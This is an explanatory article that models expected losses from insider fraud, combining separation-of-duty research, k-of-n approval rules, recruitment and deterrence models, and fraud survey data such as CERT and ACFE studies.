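# Expected loss from insiders: how sophistication interacts with the number of required approvers

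## Access, approval and expected loss

An insider is a person or other entity that uses legitimate access to something valuable against the owner's interest. Examples include a clerk who pays company money into his own account and an administrator who copies customer records before resigning. Organisations protect themselves partly by choosing and watching their staff, and partly by arranging work so that nobody can do serious harm alone. Banks and armies relied on the second method long before computers, often under the name "two-man rule". Computer scientists call it separation of duty, and accountants call it segregation of duties.

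How much protection an approval requirement gives depends on how many people must agree to an action and how capable the insider is. No standard published model combines the two, but the parts exist in research on access control, cryptography and the economics of committees, and joining them takes only simple algebra.

### A payment that one officer can release

Suppose a company holds $10 million in an account and one finance officer can release any payment from it. Suppose also that someone in that position tries to steal the money once every ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year. If every attempt succeeds and empties the account, the company's expected loss is 0.1 × $10 million = $1 million a year. This is an average over many years. The company loses nothing in about nine years out of ten and $10 million in the other.

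The expected annual loss, L, is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average loss when one does.

The company then requires a second person to agree to each payment, and later adds a third. Each of these people is an approver, meaning a person or system whose consent an action needs before it takes effect. The amount at stake stays the same, but the access path, the sequence of permissions and approvals that ends in control of the asset, has changed. The officer used to have sole control, an access path that one insider can complete without anyone else's approval, but now needs other people to approve each payment.

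Rules of this kind usually take the form "k of n", meaning that any k of n named approvers must consent. If the company has five authorised officers, it has moved from a 1-of-5 rule to 2-of-5 and then to 3-of-5. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to enforce such a rule mathematically, by dividing a secret key into n pieces so that any k of them are enough to rebuild the key, while k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it. Its example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key is convenient but makes misuse easy, and requiring every executive to take part is safe but slow, so the usual compromise is to require three signatures per cheque.

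### Counting people

The formal versions of the principle count people. Li and Wang, in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, state it as a requirement that a team of at least k users perform a sensitive task, and "releasing funds" is one of the tasks they have in mind. Their statement leaves out the steps of the task altogether. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007), in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, give a condition that a computer can check. Let the task need the permissions p₁, …, pₙ (here n counts permissions, not approvers). The system is safe if, for every choice of k − 1 users,

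perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) does not contain all of {p₁, …, pₙ}.

In words, no group of k − 1 people holds everything the task needs.

A company can easily break this condition while appearing to meet it. Li and colleagues describe a purchase with four steps: placing the order, checking the invoice, confirming that the goods arrived and authorising payment. The company wants at least three people involved, and it spreads the four permissions over five departmental roles. But Alice belongs to both the warehouse and finance, so she can confirm goods and authorise payment, and Bob belongs to both accounting and quality control, so he can check invoices and place orders. Two people can therefore complete the whole purchase, which counting the steps or roles would not reveal.

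Counting accounts is similarly misleading. In computer security, a "principal" is whatever the system grants permissions to, typically an account. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, note that several individuals may use a single principal. One person may also have two accounts. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, therefore want duties separated between users, "not just principals", and propose grouping each user's accounts before applying any rule. If the finance officer in the payment example also has an administrator's account with approval rights, a rule requiring two accounts leaves her in sole control.

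A user can also get around a separation of duties by doing the two halves of a task at different times. Some systems forbid a user to activate two conflicting roles in the same session, but Li and colleagues point out that the user can finish the first half, log out, and log in under the other role to finish the second. A change of job can have the same effect. If Bob places an order and then moves from a job that lets him place orders to one that lets him authorise payments, he can pay against his own order without ever holding both permissions at once. To catch him, the system has to record who did what on each transaction.

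Li and colleagues prove that checking the condition in general is coNP-complete, which means that no efficient method is known. But the check is easy for a computer when k is small. With k = 2, the company only has to look at each employee's permissions in turn. With k = 3 and fifty employees, it has to examine 1,225 pairs.

Because k counts people, an insider who is one of the approvers already has one of the k approvals. Shamir observes that under the three-signature rule a dishonest executive needs at least two accomplices. Theft therefore depends on the number of outside approvals, m, that the insider must obtain from others. This number is k for an insider with no vote and k − 1 for an insider with one vote. For the finance officer, who signs her own payments, m is 0, 1 and 2 at the three stages of the company's rule. For a clerk who can prepare payments but cannot sign them, m is 3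 under the final rule.

An insider can also hold more than one vote. In a variant of his scheme, Shamir gives the company's president three pieces of the key and each vice-president two, so that senior people need fewer co-signers. The president can then sign alone. The rule still requires three pieces, but m is zero for the president and for anyone who obtains the president's pieces.

### Three ways to obtain an approval

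Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea of a two-key lock to Roger Needham, who remarked in 1973 that with such a lock "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what it protects. Shamir similarly lists penetration of a computer, betrayal and human error as ways a key can leak. For an insider who needs someone else's consent, these reduce to three routes.

The insider can recruit the approver, who then consents knowingly, perhaps for a share of the money or out of loyalty or fear. This is collusion, in which two or more people knowingly cooperate in a harmful action. The insider can instead deceive the approver into agreeing to the payment in good faith, for example with a forged invoice or a supplier's account number that is really the insider's own. Or the insider can bypass the approver, who then makes no decision. This can happen through a stolen password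 or signing key, or through an override, in which somebody with enough authority sets the rule aside.

The US Government Accountability Office, which sets control standards for federal agencies, recommends segregating duties to guard against management override in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), but accepts that this cannot rule override out because employees may collude. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers for *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), and attributes more than half of such frauds to missing internal controls or the override of existing ones. That figure combines two different failures, so it does not show how common override is on its own. It still suggests that a model in which the approvers always get to decide would leave out a good deal of real fraud.

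Separation of duty forces a thief to find accomplices only if recruitment is the only way to obtain approval. Simon and Zurko write that if different people must create and approve purchase orders, fraud requires "a conspiracy of at least two", and Shamir's figure of two accomplices rests on the same reasoning. But a thief who can forge a convincing invoice, or who knows a colleague's password, can obtain the approval without a conspiracy. Separation of duty sets a minimum on the number of people whose consent or credentials a theft must use, and some or all of them may be innocent.

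### The basic model

The last ingredient is the chance of obtaining all the approvals, and the closest published ancestor comes from economics. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, study a committee of n members that accepts a project when at least k of them approve it. Members make mistakes, and each approves a bad project with the same probability p. The chance that the committee accepts a bad project is then

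h = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. When the committee must be unanimous, only the last term remains and the chance is pⁿ.

Now put a fraudulent payment in place of the bad project, and let the unanimous committee consist of the m particular people whose approval the insider needs. The chance of getting past all of them is pᵐ. Sah and Stiglitz have no thief in their model, so the rate of attempts and the size of the theft have to come from the definition of expected loss. Multiplying the three together gives

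L = λ · G(s) · p(s)ᵐ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- λ (lambda) is the number of attempts per year, 0.1 in the payment example.
- s is the insider's sophistication: whatever raises the chance of success or the size of the loss, such as authority, knowledge of the controls, technical skill, concealment or persuasion.
- G(s) is the loss when an attempt succeeds. It is $10 million in the example, and in general it grows with sophistication.
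- p(s) is the approval failure chance, the chance that an insider of sophistication s obtains one given approver's consent to a harmful action, by whichever of the three routes.
- m is the number of outside approvals.

With m = 0 the last factor equals 1, and the formula returns the original $1 million a year. It therefore assumes that an insider with sole control never fails. Suppose, for illustration, that an insider has a 0.2 chance of getting past any given approver. With one outside approval the expected loss is 0.1 × $10 million × 0.2 = $200,000 a year, and with two it is $40,000.

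Writing p as a function of s is the main departure from the economics. In the committee that Sah and Stiglitz describe, everyone wants the organisation to do well and the errors are honest. But an insider may study an approver's habits or offer a bribe, so p depends on the insider's abilities as well as the approver's care.

The exponent m applies to specified approvers, whom the insider cannot replace with others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the finance officer needs any two of her four colleagues. If she can approach all four, and a refusal does not end the attempt, Sah and Stiglitz's formula with p = 0.2 gives her about an 18% chance of getting at least two approvals, compared with 4% for two specified people. Her expected theft rises from $40,000 a year to about $181,000. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that, with k held fixed, a larger committee is more likely to accept any project, good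 or bad.

A company can prevent insiders from choosing their own approvers by assigning the approvers itself. Simon and Zurko report that David Clark and David Wilson had earlier suggested picking the people for each operation at random, so that conspirators could work together only by luck. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a milder approach in its catalogue of security controls, advising organisations to consider rotating approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion (*AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, as reproduced on myctrl.tools).

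### What the formula assumes

Multiplying p by itself is valid only if the approvers are independent, meaning that one approver's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Sophisticated insiders may be able to defeat several approvers with a single act, in which case pᵐ is too low an estimate of the risk.

The formula also assumes that all approvers are equally likely to let an attempt through. If their chances differ, the product p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ replaces pᵐ. For example, a careful approver with a chance of 0.1 and a careless one with a chance of 0.8 together let through 8% of attempts. Using their average, 0.45, in the formula would give about 20%, which is too pessimistic. Still, the careless approver adds very little, since the careful one alone would let through 10%. NIST says both approvers of a system change should have the skills and expertise to judge whether it is correct, in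 a control that myctrl.tools lists as *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*.

A fixed attempt rate is harder to defend. Simon and Zurko say separation of duty is meant to discourage fraud, because involving more people raises the risk of exposure. If they are right, λ falls as m rises, and the formula understates the benefit of extra approvers. Retries push λ the other way when a failed attempt has no consequences for the insider. Someone whose false invoice is returned with only a query can submit a better one next month, and λ then has to count every attempt.

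Finally, the formula assumes that there is no other path to the asset. In its entry on separation of duties, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces as *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, NIST warns that violations can span systems and application domains, and tells organisations to consider their systems as a whole. GAO, for example, suggests separating the people who process transactions from those who manage databases. If the finance officer can edit the payment database, she can change the destination account after her colleagues have signed, without recruiting, deceiving or impersonating anyone. The formula should use the smallest m on any path open to the insider. For her it is zero, so the expected loss is still $1 million a year under the 3-of-5 rule.

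## Loss when one person has sole control

When an insider needs nobody else's approval, m is zero and the basic formula reduces to λ · G(s). The insider's abilities then affect the expected loss mainly through G, the loss when an attempt succeeds. For a finance officer who can empty a $10 million account with a single payment, G is $10 million no matter how skilled she is. But many insiders take smaller amounts repeatedly until somebody notices, and a skilled one can take more each time and go unnoticed for longer.

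### Repeated theft

Let r be the amount an insider takes per month, T the number of months before detection, and V the total value within reach. Then

G(s) = min( r(s) · T(s), V(s) ).

The formula is simple accounting and comes from no particular study. Suppose the finance officer pays $20,000 a month to a supplier that does not exist, and an auditor notices after two years. The company loses $480,000. If she could take twice as much each month for twice as long, it would lose $1.92 million. Doubling both again gives $7.68 million. A third doubling would give $30.7 million, but the account holds only $10 million, so the loss is limited to that amount (V) and more skill adds nothing. With one such scheme every ten years, the expected loss rises from $48,000 a year to $192,000, then $768,000, and stops at $1 million.

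In practice an insider cannot choose r and T separately, because large thefts are easier to notice. Suppose the chance of detection in any month is 1% for every $10,000 taken. An officer who takes $20,000 a month lasts 50 months on average and gets $1 million. One who takes $50,000 a month lasts 20 months and also gets $1 million. Only better concealment, which lowers the 1%, would increase the total. If a routine audit adds a 2% chance each month of finding any theft, whatever its size, the slower thief's average total falls to $500,000 and the faster one's to about $714,000, so the audit favours faster theft. Checking only payments above some threshold has the opposite effect, because small payments go unchecked.

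*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen et al., 2012) describes an accountant who had sole responsibility for a staffing agency's books. She added a fake employee to the payroll and paid herself through it for six years. She took more than $100,000 in total, or only about $1,400 a month. Her supervisor, who owned the agency, found out when she was preparing to buy a house and saw that a large amount of cash was missing.

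The study's figures only weakly support its main finding, that such "low and slow" frauds do more damage. Frauds that lasted at least 32 months cost about $479,000 on average, only 25% more than the roughly $383,000 for shorter ones, and took much less per month. Cummings and colleagues find no definitive correlation between duration and damage. The pattern fits a trade-off between r and T, but it has two possible explanations. Some thieves may have stolen slowly to avoid notice, or employers may have caught the fast ones early.

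### Kinds of sophistication

Different abilities change different parts of the formula. Authority mostly raises r and V, because a branch manager can move larger sums than a teller. Knowledge of the controls lets an insider take as much as possible without setting off a check, for example by keeping each transfer just below the $10,000 that requires a manager's approval. Concealment lengthens T. Persuasion matters less here, since an insider with sole control has no approver to persuade.

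A technically skilled insider can create access that the owner never intended. In another case from Cummings and colleagues, a lead software developer at a credit card company guessed a colleague's password and used the account to install a back door in the rewards programme. The back door linked his accounts to those of large corporate customers, whose accounts the software normally prevented from earning points. He collected about 46 million points and turned $300,000 worth into cash before the company's investigators caught him.

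Authority can also help an insider conceal theft. In more than one case, a manager altered customers' account statements to hide his thefts, then insisted on delivering them by hand, against the rules, and presented this as good service. A teller who asked for the same exception would probably have had to explain why.

The phrase "sophisticated insider" can also refer to access rather than ability. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, defined it this way in May 2025, in version 2.2 of its policy on catastrophic risks. The definition concerned the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and that a thief could use to run a copy. Insiders counted as sophisticated if they had standing access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access to them. All other insiders, however skilled, posed only "basic" risk. A novice with standing access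 therefore counted as sophisticated. The definition sorted people by what they could reach, which is closer to V than to skill.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer defines sophisticated insiders and mentions them only in its record of past changes. Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December 2026. Access is still the criterion, however. Once AI can automate research, the policy recommends protection even against "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive.

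A company can list who has access more easily than it can measure how cunning they are, but people may still disagree about who belongs on the list. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, disputed whether "insiders" included staff at the cloud companies that host Claude. He estimated that the broad reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee replied that fewer outsiders than Anthropic staff would meet the definition. Each person with access is another possible source of attempts, so if everyone were equally likely to try, Habryka's two readings would imply values of λ that differ by a factor of at least 20.

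Access of this kind does not always amount to sole control, either. In its February 2026 risk report, which still used the old definition, Anthropic stated that a second employee must approve requests for access to weights. Someone who can only request access therefore needs at least one other person's approval. The company also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which caps r. At an illustrative 20 gigabytes a day, copying two terabytes would take 100 days. Part of a model is presumably worth much less to a thief than all of it, so detection on day 60 might prevent most of the loss. With cash, by contrast, whatever the insider took before detection may already be gone.

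### Skill and rank in financial fraud

Cummings and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Insider Threat Center selected 67 frauds by insiders, and 13 by outsiders for comparison, mainly from US Secret Service case files. All the cases dated from 2005 onwards, and most were at banks and other financial firms. The insider cases had to involve a computer, which excluded simple theft from cash drawers, and a victim in the United States. The researchers also required a conviction, a confession or other reliable confirmation, and enough detail to compare cases.

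Most of the 80 cases involved little technical skill. In 52 of them the offenders used access that an employer had authorised, either at the time or earlier, and in another five they got round a procedure by non-technical means, together 71% of the cases. Only six cases involved people in technical posts, half programmers and half helpdesk staff, and in four of those six the offender needed no technical method.

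The study's selection rules required the use of a computer, which should, if anything, have favoured technical offenders, so their small number is notable. But the rules also required a conviction or similar proof, which leaves out anyone skilled enough to steal without leaving a trace. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge a bias of this kind, since many employers never prosecute because the case is hard to prove, the sums are small or the publicity would be bad. The study does show that an insider can do serious damage without technical skill, but it gives no staff numbers, so it cannot show whether a programmer is less likely to steal than a teller.

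Among the non-managers in the study, six accounting employees cost their employers an average of $11,627 a month for 41 months. Fourteen customer service employees took more, $18,350 a month, but for only 10 months. The average accountant therefore caused a much larger total loss, about $472,000 compared with $191,000. Cummings and colleagues suggest this is because accountants were often the first and last line of defence for the accounts they were stealing from. Four technical employees took $4,041 a month over 26 months. The groups are so small that one unusual case could change any of these averages.

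The comparison by rank uses 31 managers and 30 non-managers. The median loss was $200,106 for managers and $112,188 for non-managers. The managers' frauds lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 months for non-managers. Dividing loss by duration gives about $6,060 a month for managers and $6,230 for non-managers. On these figures, managers stole more almost entirely because their frauds lasted longer.

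That calculation divides a median by an average, so it doesn't give either group's actual monthly take. (The study's executive summary calls the medians averages, which obscures the mismatch.) The average losses were $1,502,736 for managers and $287,792 for the others, or about $45,500 and $16,000 a month. On that basis, managers also stole much faster. But one very large case inflates the managers' average. If that case is the study's biggest fraud, which cost $28 million, the other thirty managers averaged about $620,000, or $18,800 a month, and the longer duration of managers' frauds again explains most of the difference in losses.

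The durations are also somewhat uncertain. The study gives an average of almost 32 months from the start of the fraud to its detection for the 47 insider cases with full dates. That is hard to reconcile with averages of 33 and 18 months for two groups of nearly equal size.

If the pattern holds, a higher rank lets an insider steal for longer, but not much more each month. Cummings and colleagues suggest this is because managers see more information and have less supervision. Checking managers' work sooner would then help an employer more than lowering the limit on what they can pay out. The study recommends auditing managers and accountants more often, or in more detail, than other staff.

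### Rank, tenure and education

The survey by the fraud examiners' association, ACFE, has thirty times as many cases and is not limited to finance. Fraud examiners volunteered its 2,402 cases, which span 143 countries and territories and which they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. By the survey's long-standing practice, each examiner reports only the largest case he or she investigated in the period. The losses rise steeply with rank:

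| | Employees | Managers | Owners and executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $52,000 | $125,000 | $475,000 |
| Mean loss | $890,000 | $1,183,000 | $4,198,000 |
| Lower quartile | $10,000 | $30,000 | $96,000 |
| Upper quartile | $305,000 | $564,000 | $3,200,000 |
| Number of cases | 838 | 845 | 333 |

In the survey, the median fraud by an owner or executive costs more than nine times the median fraud by an employee. The median describes a typical case, but expected loss depends on the mean, which reflects the few enormous frauds that account for much of the total. On average, frauds by owners and executives cost 4.7 times as much as frauds by employees, and frauds by managers only 1.3 times as much. These means are probably too low, since ACFE lowered the largest 2.5% of losses to a cut-off value before calculating them, and raised the smallest 2.5% to another.

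Losses also overlap so much between ranks that rank is a poor guide to the size of any single fraud. A quarter of the frauds by ordinary employees cost more than $305,000, well over twice the median for managers. Nearly half of all the cases involved more than one perpetrator, so the table describes fraud in general, not only fraud by people with sole control.

Median losses rise with tenure too, from $50,000 for people in their first year to $200,000 for those with more than ten years at the organisation. They also rise with education, from $55,000 among people with no university study to $234,000 among those with a postgraduate degree. ACFE suggests that the education pattern reflects the more complex roles and greater resources that educated staff tend to have. Tenure could work the same way, since people who stay tend to gain authority as well as knowledge of the controls. The survey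 tabulates these characteristics one at a time, so its figures cannot be used to separate the effect of an insider's knowledge from that of their position.

The results by department fit the CERT finding on technical skill. Examiners reported 74 frauds by people in information technology, with a median loss of $150,000, and 259 by people in accounting, with a median of $164,000. Again, these counts can't be turned into rates because there are no staff numbers.

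Some of the warning signs in the survey look like efforts to keep sole control. Examiners noted an unwillingness to share duties in 12% of cases and a refusal to take holidays in a smaller share. Both were among the four signs associated with the longest frauds, with median durations of 18 months or more, compared with 12 months for all cases. A colleague who covers for an absent insider may see the accounts for the first time, so an insider who never takes leave may be protecting T.

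### The missing attempt rate

Neither study can be used to estimate λ. Both include only discovered frauds, so they omit people who had the same access and did not steal, attempts that failed unnoticed, and thefts that are still going on. The survey has 333 cases by owners and executives and 838 by employees, but most organisations have far fewer owners and executives than employees, so these counts don't show that executives steal less often.

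The same selection distorts G. Suppose an examiner investigates five frauds that cost $10,000, $20,000, $50,000, $100,000 and $500,000. Their average is $136,000, but if the examiner reports only the largest, the survey records $500,000. The insiders who conceal their thefts best never enter the data, so the recorded durations are probably too short for the most sophisticated people. This may make losses look too small, while selective reporting makes them look too large, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

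The attempt rate λ of 0.1 a year in the payment example is therefore an assumption, and the expected loss is proportional to it. At 0.02 attempts a year, the expected loss from the officer's sole control is $200,000 a year, and at 0.5 it is $5 million. A company that only wants to compare two approval rules doesn't need to know λ if it is the same under both, because it cancels out of the ratio of expected losses. But λ may differ between the rules, because insiders may well try less often when they expect to fail or to face punishment.

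Adversarial risk analysis estimates how an insider will respond to an organisation's defences. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, apply it to a sequence of three decisions. The organisation first installs its defences. An insider, who typically knows about them, then decides what to do, and the organisation responds to the result. Joshi and colleagues solve the problem from the organisation's side alone and treat the insider's aims and beliefs as uncertain. Conventional game theory would instead look for an equilibrium between the two sides, and often has to assume that each knows the other's aims and beliefs.

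The organisation lists plausible values for what the insider wants and believes, and assigns a probability to each. A computer draws one combination at random and works out what such an insider would do under a given defence. After many draws, the share in which the insider attacks is the estimated probability of an attack under that defence. The organisation repeats this for its other defences and chooses the one with the best expected result for itself.

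The payment example can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that once every two years an officer with sole control seriously considers taking the $10 million. She believes the company will catch her with probability c, in which case she keeps nothing and suffers a punishment that she would regard as equivalent to losing K dollars. She steals if

(1 − c) · $10 million > c · K.

The company doesn't know K and treats every value from zero to $50 million as equally likely. If c is 0.5, she steals when K is below $10 million, which has a probability of 20%, so λ is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year. If better auditing raises c to 0.8, she steals only when K is below $2.5 million, so the probability falls to 5% and λ to 0.025. Assuming the company never recovers the money, the expected loss drops from $1 million a year to $250,000. If λ were fixed, the audit would seem worthless, because it finds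 the theft only after the account is empty.

The value of K may depend on rank. In the ACFE survey, employers dismissed 75% of the ordinary employees who committed fraud but only 52% of the owners and executives. They imposed no internal punishment on 12% of the owners and executives, compared with 2% of employees. If senior insiders expect such leniency, they have less reason to refrain from fraud, so λ would rise with authority, as G does.

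The method still needs a probability distribution for K, and reliable data on insiders are scarce. Joshi and colleagues note that many organisations report incidents only when the law requires it. An organisation that uses the method guesses what people want and fear instead of how often they steal, and it can at least examine those guesses one at a time. It also has to allow for the chance that a defence backfires. Joshi and colleagues warn that intrusive measures can make employees feel distrusted and lead them to ignore or work around procedures, which would make an insider's attack more likely to succeed.

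## What each independent approver adds to the attacker's task

When a payment needs other people's consent, the expected loss also depends on how likely the insider is to get that consent. Suppose each approver has an approval failure chance, p, of 0.05 and fails independently of the others. Suppose also that a refusal doesn't end the attempt, so the insider can try every approver.

### Chances against common rules

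Under a 2-of-3 rule, a clerk who prepares payments but cannot sign them needs approval from at least two of three officers. If he has an independent 0.05 chance of winning over each officer, his chance of winning over all three is 0.05³ = 0.000125. His chance of winning over a particular pair while the third refuses is 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.002375, and there are three pairs. His total chance is therefore 3 × 0.002375 + 0.000125 = 0.00725.

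The same counting works for any rule and gives Sah and Stiglitz's committee formula. For an insider with a vote, both k and n in the formula fall by one. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the finance officer needs approval from only one of her two colleagues, and her chance of getting it is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The dollar figures below multiply each chance by $1 million, the expected annual loss in the payment example when nobody else has to approve.

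| Rule | Clerk without a vote | Expected loss a year | Officer with a vote | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.00725 | $7,250 | 0.0975 | $97,500 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.0226 | $22,600 | 0.1855 | $185,500 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.00116 | $1,160 | 0.0140 | $14,000 |

The officer is 8 to 13 times as likely to succeed as the clerk because she can provide one of the signatures herself. A company can remove this advantage by barring anyone who starts a payment from approving it. Under the 2-of-3 rule, she would then need both of her colleagues to approve the payment, and the expected loss would fall from $97,500 a year to $2,500.

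Moving from 2-of-3 to 2-of-5 triples the clerk's chance, although he still needs only two approvals, because the number of pairs who could approve his payment rises from three to ten. Adding an officer never takes away an approval he already has. It helps him only when he would otherwise be one approval short, and then it gives him a 5% chance of getting the last one. If the company had 100 officers and still required only two signatures, he would succeed about 96% of the time.

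Raising k, the number of required signatures, lowers the expected loss. With five officers, the expected loss from the clerk is about $226,000 a year if one signature is enough, $22,600 with two, $1,160 with three, $30 with four and 31 cents with five. Each added signature divides the loss by a larger number than the one before but saves fewer dollars. The last figures are too small to believe, because the risk of one forged document fooling all five officers is far greater than the risk of five separate failures.

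The benefit of a larger panel also depends on the insider's skill. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 cuts the clerk's chance of success by a factor of about six when p is 0.05, but by a factor of less than two when p is 0.2. At p = 0.5 he has an even chance under both rules. Above that, the larger panel is slightly easier to beat. At p = 0.6, for example, he succeeds 68% of the time against 3-of-5 and 65% against 2-of-3.

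Bitcoin owners face a similar choice, because they can lock their funds so that any k of n keys will release them. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) mentions 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 as common rules and argues that owners should choose by minimising expected loss instead of following convention. It describes each rule only by the ratio of k to n, which makes 2-of-3 equivalent to 4-of-6, though it acknowledges that the two may differ in practice. With independent failures at p = 0.05, an attacker's chance against 4-of-6 is about 0.00009, or one eighty-fourth of the chance against 2-of-3. The ratio is also higher for 2-of-3 than for 3-of-5, even though 3-of-5 is about six times as hard to beat at this p.

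### Recruiting accomplices one at a time

The binomial calculation treats a refusal as harmless to the insider. That may be reasonable for deception, because an approver who rejects a forged invoice may take it for a mistake. But a colleague who turns down a share of stolen money knows about the plan and may report it. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) quotes a 2015 article on accounting fraud in which Dai and Handley-Schachler argue that a conspiracy makes detection more likely because a member, or "someone who has been approached to join the conspiracy", may report the fraud.

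A simple search model takes this into account. It follows from elementary probability and comes from no particular study. Each person the insider approaches joins with chance a, reports the plan with chance r, or refuses and stays silent. A report ends the attempt. If the insider never runs out of people to ask, silent refusals only cost time, and the outcome depends on whether the next person to do anything else joins or reports. That person joins with chance a/(a + r). The chance of gaining m accomplices before anyone reports is therefore

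(a / (a + r))ᵐ.

Suppose a is 0.1 and r is 0.3, invented values that describe a workplace where people are three times as likely to report an approach as to accept it. The insider then has a 25% chance of finding one accomplice, a 6.25% chance of finding two and a 1.6% chance of finding three.

In practice, the finance officer can recruit only people who can sign. Under the 2-of-3 rule, she needs one of her two colleagues. The first joins with probability 0.1 and refuses silently with probability 0.6, in which case she can ask the second. Her total chance of recruiting one is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 16%, compared with 25% when candidates are plentiful.

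Under the 3-of-5 rule she needs two accomplices from four colleagues. She may complete her team with the second, third or fourth person she asks, and adding those cases gives

0.1² × (1 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.6²) = 3.3%,

or about half of the 6.25%. In the payment example, the expected loss from recruitment alone is $160,000 a year under 2-of-3 and about $33,000 under 3-of-5.

If nobody ever reported an approach, her chance would be 19% when she needs one accomplice and 5.2% when she needs two. The risk of a report therefore reduces these chances by 16% and 37% respectively. It also limits how much a large pool can help her. In the binomial model, an insider who can ask enough people is almost certain to succeed, but in the search model, her chance of finding one accomplice never exceeds 25%, however many colleagues she has.

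An insider's sophistication affects this result mainly through whom they choose to ask. Someone who can recognise colleagues in debt, or with a grudge against the company, might reverse the two probabilities, so that a is 0.3 and r is 0.1. If candidates are plentiful, the chance of finding two accomplices then rises from 6.25% to 56%. The company can respond by making reporting easier. If r doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while a stays at 0.1, the chance falls from 6.25% to 2%.

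### The smallest theft worth attempting

These calculations start from an insider who has already decided to steal. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats that decision as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he or she could get by using the same time and resources in another way. Let Y be the income from the offence, c the chance of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the person's utility function. The expected utility is then

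c · U(Y − f) + (1 − c) · U(Y).

For someone indifferent to risk, this amounts to the gain minus the expected penalty, Y − c · f.

Becker considers individual offenders, but the reasoning extends easily to a team. Suppose an insider and m accomplices would share loot of B equally. The theft succeeds with chance P, and each member faces an expected penalty of D. A member expects to receive P · B/(m + 1), so the theft pays only if

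P · B ≥ (m + 1) · D.

The smallest theft worth attempting is therefore (m + 1) · D/P. If D is $1 million and P is 0.5, a lone thief needs at least $2 million, a pair $4 million and a team of three $6 million. Dividing the money unequally does not lower these amounts, because the total still has to compensate everyone for the risk.

The minimum rises faster if a bigger team is also less likely to succeed. Suppose each additional member multiplies P by 0.8. A pair then needs $5 million, a team of three about $9.4 million and a team of four $15.6 million, which is more than the account holds. The company could use these minimums to set its payment limits. If it limited each payment to $4 million, the pair would have no reason to try unless they expected to get away with it more than once.

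Sharing the proceeds also lowers the attempt rate. In the earlier deterrence example, an officer with an even chance of getting caught considers the theft once every two years and, acting alone, goes ahead 20% of the time. With one accomplice, her gain halves to $5 million and she goes ahead 10% of the time. With two, she gets $3.3 million and goes ahead 6.7% of the time.

Her colleagues may weigh the offer the same way. The chance that a given colleague joins, a, is then 0.1 if she needs one accomplice but only 0.067 if she needs two. If r stays at 0.3 and candidates are plentiful, she has a 25% chance of finding the single accomplice and a 3.3% chance of finding both. If the company never recovers the money, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.25 × $10 million = $125,000 a year with one outside approval, and about $11,000 with two. With λ and a both held at 0.1, the figures would be $250,000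 and $62,500. Even the lower figures may be too high, because the calculation leaves out her fear that somebody will report her while she is recruiting.

A risk-neutral person considers a 20% chance of a $5 million penalty as bad as a 40% chance of a $2.5 million one. But Becker shows that people who like risk respond more to the probability of punishment, and people who dislike it respond more to the severity. He cites studies by Smigel and Ehrlich of seven felonies, in which probability usually had the stronger effect.

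If insiders behave like those offenders, needing accomplices may deter them more than the risk-neutral condition implies, because each accomplice adds to the chance of getting caught. However, the seven felonies included robbery, burglary and car theft but not embezzlement. A finance officer with a good salary may well be more cautious than a burglar, in which case the size of the penalty would matter more.

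### Keeping the secret

Each accomplice is also someone who may talk later. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, models this risk in order to judge whether large conspiracies could stay secret. He assumes that a leak by any one conspirator, deliberate or accidental, exposes the whole scheme, and that each conspirator has the same small chance of leaking in any year. Calling that chance q, the probability that all N conspirators keep quiet for a year is (1 − q)ᴺ. For a group of constant size, the chance of exposure within t years is

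1 − exp(−t · (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)).

Grimes estimates q from three secrets that came out: PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from African-American men with syphilis; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumes that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. His estimates of q range from about 4 to 245 in a million per year.

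Even at his lowest estimate, Grimes calculates a 95% chance that a faked moon landing would be exposed within four years, supposing it involved all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak. At his highest estimate, a lone thief has only a 0.24% chance of exposure through a leak in ten years, and a team of three has a 0.73% chance. Ross's *Can You Keep a Secret?* similarly concludes that arguments based on the risk of leaks cannot rule out a small conspiracy that has no need to add members.

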